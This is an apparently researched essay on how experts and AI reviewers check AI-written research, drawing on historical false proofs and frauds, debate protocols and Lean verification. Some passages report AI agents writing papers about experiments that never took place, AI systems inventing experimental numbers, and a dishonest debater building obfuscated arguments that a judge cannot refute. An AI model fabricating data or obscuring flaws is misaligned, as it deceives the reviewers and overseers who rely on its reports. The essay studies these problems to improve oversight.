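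AI reviews are already common, whether or not a conference provides them. Detection software labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues compared review scores with final decisions on papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a better average score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time using human reviews, and 71% using AI-generated ones. The committee saw the scores before it decided and may have given more weight to the human ones, so the gap does not show that people were better at finding flaws.

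The AAAI-26 system avoids part of this criticism because it gives no scores for an author to raise, but a polished rewrite might still lead the system to write fewer criticisms.

BadScientist, a study by Jiang and colleagues, was a harsher test. As Liu and colleagues describe it, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that had never taken place and submitted them to AI reviewers. The highest acceptance rate was 82%. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance, so a test of reviewers has to record both the problems they find and the decisions they make. The study didn't test human reviewers, but it does show that an AI review can't yet replace evidence that the experiments happened.

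### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

These tests hold either the papers or the reviewers fixed. In practice, authors learn what reviewers reward, and reviewers adjust to the papers they receive. Liu and colleagues modeled this process mathematically. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed mainly at acceptance. Reviewers, with or without AI, choose between assessing papers carefully and judging them quickly by outward signs of quality. Members of both groups gradually switch to whichever option benefits them more.

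In the model, acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and the author's payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost of the work. In the main example, exploratory work costs 0.2 and acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1.

| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work: chance of acceptance | 65% | 45% |
| Exploratory work: payoff | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented work: chance of acceptance | 45% | 65% |
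| Acceptance-oriented work: payoff | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If *y* is the share of quick reviews, the advantage of acceptance-oriented work is −0.1 + 0.4*y*. It becomes positive once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, so authors can start switching to it while most reviewing is still careful. If *x* is the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented work, the advantage of quick review for reviewers is −0.2 + 0.4*x*. It grows with *x* because papers that take less effort to write add to reviewers' workload, and it becomes positive once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented work.

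The model therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, everybody does exploratory research and careful reviewing. In the other, everybody does acceptance-oriented research and quick reviewing, and nobody gains by changing alone. The acceptance rate is 65% in both, so a conference could not tell them apart by counting publications. But if an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6, the average value per submission is 0.65 in the careful outcome and 0.39 in the quick one.

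The loss of value depends on these numbers, which Liu and colleagues chose for illustration. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 1.2 instead of 0.6, the quick outcome would be better, with an average value of 0.78. The model shows how a decline in reviewing could sustain itself, but not that this is happening at any conference.

It also suggests why small reforms might fail. In the example, a community stuck in the quick outcome is certain to recover only if independent, careful reviewers decide more than 75% of submissions, or if careful reviewing earns a reward worth more than a fifth of an acceptance. A temporary reward can be enough if it lasts until careful reviewing is worthwhile without it. If it ends sooner, the community returns to the quick outcome.

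Faster writing can give authors a reason to switch from exploratory to acceptance-oriented work even if reviewers remain careful. If acceptance-oriented authors can submit two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, their payoff under careful review doubles from 0.35 to 0.70, while the exploratory author still gets 0.45.

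## False work that expert communities accepted, and how it was found out

After a result is published, other researchers may repeat the experiment, try the method on a new problem, or notice that the conclusion contradicts something they already know. This later checking has no deadline and anyone can take part, so it can catch flaws that two or three referees missed. It can also be slow. In five well-known cases, competent people believed false work for anywhere from six months to more than two decades.

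### Kempe's map-colouring proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, an English barrister and mathematician, published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. James Joseph Sylvester, a leading mathematician, had commissioned the paper for his new *American Journal of Mathematics*, according to the page *Kempe, Sir Alfred Bray* on the MacTutor history of mathematics website.

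Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He left that country blank and assumed the rest of the map was already coloured with four colours. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the blank country. The harder case is a country whose four neighbours are red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Kempe followed the chain of red and blue countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue, so red becomes free. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow along the chain that starts at the green neighbour then leaves the yellow neighbour unchanged, so green becomes free.

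All of this is correct, but when a country has five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, and he assumed that he could make both. Each swap works on its own, but the chains can cross, and the two swaps together can then give neighbouring countries the same colour. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which this happens. Six years later, Charles-Jean de La Vallée Poussin independently found the same flaw with a map of 15 regions, which anybody can check with a pencil.

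Heawood's map can still be coloured with four colours. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) points out that the map refuted Kempe's argument but not the four-colour theorem. Because the theorem is true, anyone who had tested it by colouring maps would have become more confident in Kempe's proof. Most of his argument was sound, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used some of its ideas in the first correct proof, in 1976.

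Mathematicians paid attention to the paper in the meantime. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* reports that Kempe won great acclaim and published two improved versions, evidently without noticing the flaw himself. One of them interested the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who produced his own proof in 1880. Tait's proof was also wrong, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that both proofs stood for 11 years.

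### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 article for the Institute for Advanced Study.

A paper that Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93 contained a key lemma that was false as stated. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work, and none of them noticed the problem. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky then proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

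The other error lasted longer, even though somebody had pointed it out. Alexander Grothendieck had suggested that algebraic structures called ∞-groupoids could record everything about a space that survives bending and stretching. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov claimed to have proved that even "strict" ∞-groupoids, in which the rules for combining elements hold exactly, could do this.

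In 1998 Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, argued that this was impossible. The main idea takes only a few lines of algebra. In a strict structure, there are two ways of combining certain elements, written ∗₀ and ∗₁, and an exact rule connects them:

(a ∗₀ b) ∗₁ (c ∗₀ d) = (a ∗₁ c) ∗₀ (b ∗₁ d).

Let *e* be the element that changes nothing when combined with another in either way. Then

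a ∗₁ b = (a ∗₀ e) ∗₁ (e ∗₀ b) = (a ∗₁ e) ∗₀ (e ∗₁ b) = a ∗₀ b,

a ∗₁ b = (e ∗₀ a) ∗₁ (b ∗₀ e) = (e ∗₁ b) ∗₀ (a ∗₁ e) = b ∗₀ a.

The two operations are therefore the same, and the order of *a* and *b* makes no difference. In a looser structure, changing the order can leave a trace, and an ordinary sphere has a property that depends on this trace. A strict structure can't represent that property, so it can't fully describe the sphere. Simpson wrote that the phenomenon was already well known. He contributed an argument general enough to cover Kapranov and Voevodsky's construction.

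Voevodsky remained sure until the autumn of 2013 that he and Kapranov were right. They had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. Simpson had not found the mistake in their proof, so in principle the mistake could have been in his own argument. Voevodsky adds that mathematicians rely heavily on reputation, and that his and Kapranov's were both strong by then. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov.

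Finding the faulty step took longer than refuting the theorem. In 2017, *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* reported that most people seemed to accept Simpson's conclusion but that it was unclear where the original proof went wrong. *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories* (2020) traced the mistake to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which says that a sequence of elementary moves always leads from one diagram to another, and gave a counterexample. *Semi-strictification of $(\infty, n)$-categories* (2025) also credits Simon Henry with identifying specific mistakes in 2019, which was 28 years after the full paper appeared.

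### Invisible rays, repeated noise and a missing laboratory

In 1903 Prosper-René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy who had made an early measurement of the speed of radio waves, announced a new kind of radiation that he called N-rays. Physicists had discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, so another kind of ray seemed plausible. To detect N-rays, Blondlot watched a faint spark or glowing screen in a dark room and judged by eye whether it got slightly brighter. Dozens of other researchers, mostly in France, reported seeing the effect. Several leading physicists elsewhere saw nothing, but believers could blame untrained eyes or badly adjusted equipment.

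The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. During one demonstration, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays out so that an observer could read off their positions. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on reporting the rays as before. After Wood described this in *Nature*, few people outside Nancy still believed in N-rays. The earlier confirmations were weak evidence because, as in Blondlot's own experiments, the observers knew what they were supposed to see.

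Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs, reported spectacular results with semiconductors until 2002, including transistors made from a single layer of molecules. *Science* and *Nature* published many of his papers, and he won three prizes in two years. He had respected co-authors and worked at one of the world's best industrial laboratories, and physicists had already hoped that better materials would produce many of the results he reported. Other groups failed to reproduce his results, but they could blame their own samples because the materials were hard to prepare.

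Physicists caught Schön by looking closely at his graphs. Lydia Sohn, then at Princeton, noticed that two experiments at very different temperatures had identical noise, the random variation in measurements, which should never repeat exactly. Schön said he had sent in the wrong graph by mistake, but Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper. Bell Labs appointed a committee to investigate. It asked for the raw data and learned that Schön had deleted most of it. In September 2002 the committee reported that he had committed misconduct in at least 16 instances. It cleared his co-authors, none of whom had witnessed his most important results.

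In the most recent case, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper in November 2024 on how an AI tool affected research at an unnamed American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams using the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and generated 17% more product innovations. Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* reports that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings, that the economist David Autor praised the work, and that Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel prize, called it "fantastic".

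Both economists were well qualified to judge the paper's economics. The paper described a randomised introduction of the tool, the kind of evidence economists most want, and its conclusions seemed plausible. But they had no direct way to tell from the text whether the laboratory and its data were as described. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science came to them with concerns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI’s productivity benefits*. The economists told MIT, which began a confidential review in February.

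On 16 May, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) announced that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor said the same and advised people not to rely on the findings. MIT did not disclose the outcome of its review, citing student privacy laws, so it has not publicly explained what was wrong with the data. The paper's author had submitted it to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, but it had not yet passed peer review. Critics who reread it after the announcement found the results suspiciously tidy and the account of the materials science thin.

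| Claim | Years believed | Who believed it | What exposed it | Would rereading alone have done so? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem | 1879–1890 | Mathematicians generally | A counterexample to one step | In principle, but it took 11 years |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | About 1990 to 1998, and until 2013 by Voevodsky | Its authors, and other mathematicians until they began to doubt it | A counterexample to the conclusion | In principle, but nobody located the mistake for 28 years |
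| N-rays | 1903–1904 | Many French scientists | A direct test, in which Wood removed the prism | No |
| Schön's semiconductor results | Until 2002 | Co-authors, journals and prize committees | Inspection of data | Only by comparing graphs across papers |
| Toner-Rodgers's findings | November 2024 to May 2025 | Leading economists and journalists | An outsider's question, then a review by MIT | It might have raised doubts, but could not have settled them |

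### Two claims that experts doubted

Experts don't believe every impressive announcement. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion near room temperature, using palladium electrodes in heavy water. As evidence, they reported more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and a few laboratories quickly reported supporting results. Utah funded a National Cold Fusion Institute, which opened that August and closed in 1991.

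Most nuclear physicists were sceptical from the start, because the known fusion reactions should also have produced neutrons. Each watt of heat should have come with roughly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to give anybody nearby a fatal dose within an hour. Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed, and researchers elsewhere who carefully tried to repeat the experiment found neither the heat nor the neutrons. By November, a panel for the US Department of Energy had concluded that the evidence was not persuasive.

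In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, had travelled about 730 km from CERN, near Geneva, to a laboratory in Italy and arrived some 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had searched for a mistake for months and asked other physicists to help find one. Most physicists assumed that there was one. They had good reason, since neutrinos from an exploding star had reached Earth in 1987 within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. (The comparison was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had much lower energies.)

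OPERA repeated the measurement in November with shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same result. This ruled out one source of error, but the test used the same timing system. That system turned out to have a badly connected optical cable and a faulty clock. ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, then timed neutrinos from the same source with its own equipment and found that they travelled no faster than light.

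The doubters could reject each claim by working out what else would have to be true if it were right, and seeing that it wasn't, without finding the loose cable or the flaw in the heat measurements. In the five cases of mistaken belief, experts had less reason to make this check because the conclusions fitted what they expected. But relying on that fit has also led experts to reject surprising claims that were correct, such as continental drift. We therefore can't infer from two successful refusals how often expert scepticism is right.

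### From these cases to AI

A flawed AI argument with an expected conclusion might fool experts just as easily. Voevodsky thought that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments they know to be correct. A fluent AI argument can easily resemble correct ones, and an AI system can earn trust. If a system has been right nine times out of ten, as ProofCouncil was in First Proof's third batch, a referee may be as inclined to believe its next proof as Kempe's readers were to believe his.

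But these cases don't show how often experts fail. They are famous because somebody exposed them, and because the claims or the people involved were important. Suppose a field accepts 10,000 results and five of them later cause a scandal. Those five could be the only flawed results, or there could be 2,000, with the rest still undiscovered. The planted-error studies of peer reviewers are better evidence, because the researchers knew how many errors there were to find.

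Fame also affects which corrections people remember. MacTutor's *Alfred Bray Kempe* notes that Kempe is now probably best known for his wrong proof, but that an obituary didn't mention it. Voevodsky's article describes a less famous case, in which Andrei Suslin found a mistake in an important 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it came out. The repair replaced one paragraph with 30 pages and did not become public until 1993. Errors that referees catch before publication get no publicity. Famous cases therefore make careful reading look less effective than it is.

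The N-ray, Schön and Toner-Rodgers cases also differ from most AI arguments in what went wrong. N-rays came from misread observations, Schön made up data, and MIT no longer trusts the data behind Toner-Rodgers's paper. Checking the reasoning, however carefully, would not have settled whether those data were real. Some AI systems have also invented numbers in experimental papers, so these cases support asking for the raw data, logs and code behind AI-written ones. Only the mathematical cases involved the subtle kind of flaw that a referee has to find in an AI proof. Voevodsky turned to proof assistants to catch such flaws. He names Simpson and Thomas Hales among the few mathematicians who were already promoting them. Hales's own proof had been too long for its referees to certify fully.

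The communities eventually corrected themselves, often before the mistake had done much damage. Mathematicians stopped using Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem long before anyone found the faulty sentence. Sometimes one or two people with an unusual question or skill made the correction, which is encouraging if there are many such people and they have time to look.

Independent tests outperformed repeated reading within individual cases, so their advantage is harder to dismiss as an effect of fame. Kempe revised his proof twice without seeing the flaw that a single map exposed. French laboratories confirmed N-rays repeatedly by Blondlot's method, and OPERA's second run reproduced its first mistake. Each successful test removed something the earlier checks shared, such as an observer's expectations or a timing system. Reading can also work if the reader takes nothing for granted. Deligne's step-by-step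 check revealed an error that several seminars had missed, perhaps because their members were reading to learn and use the theory.

For AI-written research, this suggests that working through a small example or measuring the result another way is a better check than asking the same system to recheck its proof or giving the proof to another reader with the same background. But a test can refute a conclusion without showing where the argument fails, and experts may then keep believing the argument, as Voevodsky did for 15 years after Simpson's paper.

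The delay matters more as output grows. Suppose a field accepts ten flawed results a year and takes five years to expose each one. About 50 uncorrected results will then be in circulation at any time. If AI raises output so much that 100 flawed results get through each year, the number will rise to 500 unless correction also gets faster. AI might help with that, as it did when it flagged errors in FrontierMath. To keep the number at 50, the field would have to expose each flawed result within six months. The Toner-Rodgers case took about that long, even though the paper had already been in the national press.

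## Arguments that no single expert can check from end to end

Anyone with a pencil could check the map that refuted Kempe's proof. But many arguments are too broad for one person to check, because they draw on several fields and no expert has training in all of them. Reviewers then have to take parts of the argument on trust.

The philosopher John Hardwig called this situation epistemic dependence in a 1985 article of that name. His main example was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, because it took more working years than one person has and more specialities than one person can learn. Some would not even have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concluded that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think somebody else has it.

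Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that this trust requires the specialist to be honest, competent and conscientious, and to know where their competence ends. Colleagues can judge these qualities, imperfectly, from a person's training, record and reputation. They have much less evidence of this kind about a new AI model, so they look for a substitute.

The computer scientist Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an AI proof in his own area that left him depending on software and other people's knowledge. The problem concerns two players who share quantum entanglement and must win many copies of a game at once. Yuen had taken the problem furthest, proving in 2016 that the players' chance of success falls at a polynomial rate as the number of copies grows, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI later sent him a proof that it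 does. The proof starts from his paper, then uses techniques that he thinks specialists in two other fields probably know between them. Yuen says he will need time to digest it, but he presumes it is correct because there is "supposedly" a version in Lean, a proof assistant.

### Where a divided review breaks

An editor can send each part of a broad argument to a different specialist. Suppose an AI system argues, in sections on biology, clinical trials, statistics, economics and law, that a city should screen all adults for a disease. Each specialist might correctly approve their own section even though the argument fails as a whole.

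A word can change meaning between sections of an argument that different experts check. Suppose a statistician approves a sentence saying that screening has a "significant" effect on deaths, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce such data. An economist then takes "significant" to mean large and approves a calculation that assumes many lives saved. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mismatch in units. One program reported the thrusters' effect in pound-force seconds, and another read the figures as newton-seconds, so they were off by a factor of about 4.5.

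Researchers can also drop a finding's qualifications when they use it as a premise in another field. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a one-paragraph letter reporting that few hospital patients treated with opioids had become addicted. In a 2017 letter to the same journal, Leung and colleagues traced 608 later citations of the 1980 letter. Of the citing works, 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. A reviewer who looked up the reference would have found a real letter with roughly the right numbers. The mistake was to apply those numbers to people taking the drugs at home for months.

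Editors seldom ask anyone to look for such problems. They choose reviewers by subject, and whether the economics section uses the trial result correctly does not fall clearly within economics or medicine. Human co-authors find some mismatches while they write, because the economist has to ask the statistician what a number means. An AI system that writes all five sections lacks this check, though it may use terms more consistently than five co-authors would.

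### What long arguments and unchecked joins cost

Small doubts add up quickly in a long argument. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, needs all of them, and each is 98% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

Suppose an argument has 20 steps and a reviewer is justifiably 98% confident in each one. If errors in the steps are independent, the reviewer still has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong about the whole argument. For the argument to be 95% likely to be sound, each step would have to be about 99.7% likely to be right. These figures change if the errors are not independent. With each step 98% likely to be right, the argument would be sound 98% of the time if errors always occurred together, and 60% of the time if they never did.

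The joins between sections add places for a flaw to hide. Suppose five specialists each catch 90% of the flaws in their own section, but the review catches only 30% of flaws in the four joins. If an argument has one flaw, equally likely to be in any of the nine places, the detection rate is

(5 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3) / 9 ≈ 63%.

In this invented example, about 85% of the flaws that survive are in the connections between sections. Checking those connections would therefore help much more than hiring better specialists for the sections.

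| Detection rate in sections | Detection rate in joins | Detection rate for the whole argument |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 63% |
| 99% | 30% | 68% |
| 90% | 60% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

There are four joins only if each section depends on its neighbours alone. If all five sections depend on one another, there are ten joins, and the detection rate in the top row falls to 50%. The loss is smaller if authors make fewer mistakes in joins than in sections.

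### Knowing that a conclusion is false without finding the flaw

A reviewer may be sure that a long argument is wrong but unable to find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in a 2020 post on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. They found that a dishonest debater could build an argument from so many plausible steps that the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not identify the false step.

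For example, suppose a 600-digit number *N* is the product of two different primes. A quick test can show that *N* is not prime without finding either factor. Someone who claims that *N* is prime could divide the numbers between 1 and √*N* into a million ranges and assert, for each range, that it contains no factor of *N*. Exactly one of these assertions is false. A reviewer who examines one at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false one, and the person making the argument may not know which it is either.

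Here the reviewer can ignore the argument and show the judge the result of the quick test. The problem is harder when a reviewer's doubts rest on long experience that the judge can't check. If the judge accepts every long argument in which nobody finds a flaw, obfuscated arguments will pass, but rejecting every one that an expert disbelieves will also reject sound arguments for surprising conclusions.

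Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low, and the two continue with a smaller claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

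In the example with *N*, the estimator could give each range a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor. Those small chances add up to one expected factor, so the estimates don't support the claim that *N* is prime. The prover could object that the chance for a particular range should be zero, but it would gain almost nothing from such a small correction. To gain more, it would have to know where the factor is.

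The protocol's guarantee for honest provers depends on a stability assumption, which is that a true claim must have an argument whose conclusion survives small changes in how likely its steps seem. The 20-step chain is unstable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 99.9% to 98%, the probability of the whole argument falls from 98% to 67%. If instead 20 independent studies address the same question and a majority is enough to settle it, the same change makes almost no difference. The guarantee is therefore more promising for conclusions with several separate lines of support than for long proofs that one false step can invalidate. The guarantee is also theoretical and assumes that the person judges the final, simple claims correctly.

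### Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture

Mathematicians have argued for years over a proof of the abc conjecture that few of them can follow. The conjecture is about whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and for which *a* + *b* = *c*. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 1 + 8 = 9, where the primes are 2 and 3 and their product is 6. Roughly, the conjecture is that large exceptions are rare. More exactly, it is that for any power greater than 1, *c* exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

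In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totalling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, with its own vocabulary, so specialists needed months of study before they could begin to judge the argument. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German experts in neighbouring areas, spent about a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. In their report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they identified what they called a gap in the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and said that small changes could not repair it.

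The dispute is about how parts of the theory fit together. Mochizuki works with many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares measurements made in different copies. Scholze and Stix argued that matching the copies consistently makes the crucial inequality uninformative. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by merging copies that must be kept separate.

A journal published by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and printed them in 2021. He was its chief editor but took no part in the decision. A small group of mathematicians, many connected with Kyoto, accepts the proof, but most number theorists do not consider the conjecture proved. Scholze and Stix named the disputed step, which a reviewer of an obfuscated argument can't do, but that didn't settle the matter because the two sides disagree about what the step means. Testing the conclusion wouldn't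 settle it either, since most experts expect the conjecture to be true. In 2025 Mochizuki endorsed translating the theory into Lean, which would force both sides to state exactly how the copies relate.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In OpenAI's Yang–Mills case, Lean code existed before the reviewers began. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, an earlier post on the blog that disputed the result, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model produced its written proof on 9 September and that the translation into Lean was complete on 16 October. OpenAI's 26 October announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and says the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

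Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI immediately published the manuscripts for its other results that day, in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI left the release of the physics work to the committee of five. The researchers who had proposed the computer-science hypothesis joined the group examining the model's claimed disproof of it.

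According to the blog, only one of the five, Arthur Jaffe, is an expert in the rigorous construction of such theories. He and Edward Witten also wrote the official description of the prize problem. The committee was therefore well placed to judge whether the theorem matched the problem, but less so to follow the 1,147-page construction.

That division of labour suited the checks needed on how the parts fitted together. In their second statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking that the code used the standard definitions and agreed with the written proof. Another OpenAI result had already shown why the second check matters. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the company's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with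 its Lean code and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Still, readers could not rely on the code as a check of the proof in the paper.

The Yang–Mills committee found a mismatch between the code and the announcement. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues say the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory. A comment under *Secret Unified Physics Slop* explains how that can happen. Mathematicians say a quantum theory exists if they can construct something that obeys certain axioms, but the result might be a complicated construction of a different theory, such as one whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. If the committee had only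 confirmed that the code ran, it would have approved a theorem that did not yet support the announcement.

Douglas and colleagues also found that the proof did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Mint reports that the proof extends techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten says Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans" it would have succeeded by the 1990s. The result is more believable because the model continued a route that experts already thought might work.

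The committee's decision to withhold the written proof was controversial, and a group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases called for immediate publication. Douglas and colleagues argue that a short delay lets reviewers publish a result together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish, and they compare the delay to the few days preprint servers take to screen papers. A commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, replies that this was more like publishing remarkable titles and abstracts while holding back the papers. The objection is strong because OpenAI had already announced the result and outsiders could not examine the argument for it. Delaying the announcement as well would have avoided the problem.

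On 25 November the committee relented and released everything it still held, marking it as unassessed and noting the problems it already knew about. It said it would not delay releases again until physicists had openly discussed the policy, preferably through a professional society, and that it would recruit more experts.

In addition to Yang–Mills theory on its own, the released manuscript covers quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, and a theory that OpenAI presented as a "completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of particles. *The Shepherds Release the Flock* calls the committee's assessments of these two parts highly incomplete. It also objects that the second theory has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. If so, the announcement describes the theory wrongly, and someone reviewing only the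 proof would have no reason to notice.

### What helps

The most direct remedy is to assign each join a reviewer, who checks whether the later section uses a result exactly as the earlier one established it. For the screening proposal, the statistician and the economist could spend half an hour together on the size of the effect, its units and the people it applies to. In the invented example above, raising detection in the joins from 30% to 60% helped more than making the section reviewers nearly perfect. The difficulty is finding people who know enough of both fields, or persuading two specialists to work together.

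Shared definitions make that job easier. Authors can define each important term once and state the source, conditions and uncertainty of each borrowed result. Citations of the 1980 letter would then have kept the words "in hospital patients". A proof assistant enforces shared definitions within a proof, because a definition in its code has the same meaning wherever it appears. It can't check whether readers have that meaning in mind.

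Where possible, reviewers should also test the conclusion separately from the argument for it. The city could try screening in a few districts before it paid for the rest. In mathematics, it is often most useful to test an intermediate claim. In 1984 Louis de Branges announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture in a manuscript of several hundred pages. The proof depended on inequalities from a field outside his own. His colleague Walter Gautschi tested many cases by computer and found no exception. Gautschi then asked Richard Askey, a specialist in that field, who recognised that the inequalities followed from a theorem he and George Gasper had published eight years earlier. Mathematicians in Leningrad worked through the rest with de Branges over several weeks and confirmed the proof.

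## Proofs too long to read: what machine checking leaves for the expert

A few specialists confirmed de Branges's proof in several weeks. AI systems can now produce proofs of several million lines, which no group of readers could check that way. Mathematicians check such proofs with proof assistants, and the expert's main job is then to make sure the software checked the right claim.

### How a proof assistant works

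The user of a proof assistant supplies a formal statement and a formal proof. The statement is the theorem written in a precise language, in which each term is defined using simpler terms. The proof sets out every step from the basic axioms to the theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm that a company's accounts add up without knowing the business.

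A simple example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal definition might be that a number is even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. The proof starts with two even numbers, *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*, and rearranges their sum as (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which has the required form. The kernel checks that each rearrangement uses a rule of addition that somebody has already proved.

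Writing out every such step would be too tedious, so users write in shorthand and a much larger program expands it. A bug in the larger program may produce an invalid step, but the kernel should then reject it, so users only have to trust the kernel.

In Lean, the proof assistant that most of these projects use, an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof. Other people can then build on the unproved result, though Lean reports the gap. An author can also add axioms. A file that compiles may therefore still rest on something nobody has proved.

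Some mathematicians turned to proof assistants because referees could not fully check certain proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. After four years, the 12 referees for *Annals of Mathematics* would only say that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales announced a project to formalise the proof in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. In the meantime, Georges Gonthier formalised the four-colour theorem (Buzzard, *The rise of formalism in mathematics*). In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze asked users of the proof assistant Lean to check one of his proofs. Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* reports that nobody else knew the area well enough to check it, and that the Lean users took half a year to confirm that he was right.

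Formalisation, the translation of a statement or proof into a proof assistant's language, used to be slow. Floris van Doorn, a mathematician in Bonn, told Spektrum that a single textbook page could take days or weeks to formalise. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years formalising Fermat's Last Theorem. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Claude completed his project in 11 days, with about 14 million lines of code.

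### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize problems. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which are closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Some of these zeros are at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single line in the complex plane.

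Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note, but no readable proof. He had suggested the approach, but Claude then went further than he could follow in detail, so parts of his own theorem exceeded his competence. He admitted that he was presenting "a complete argument before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026).

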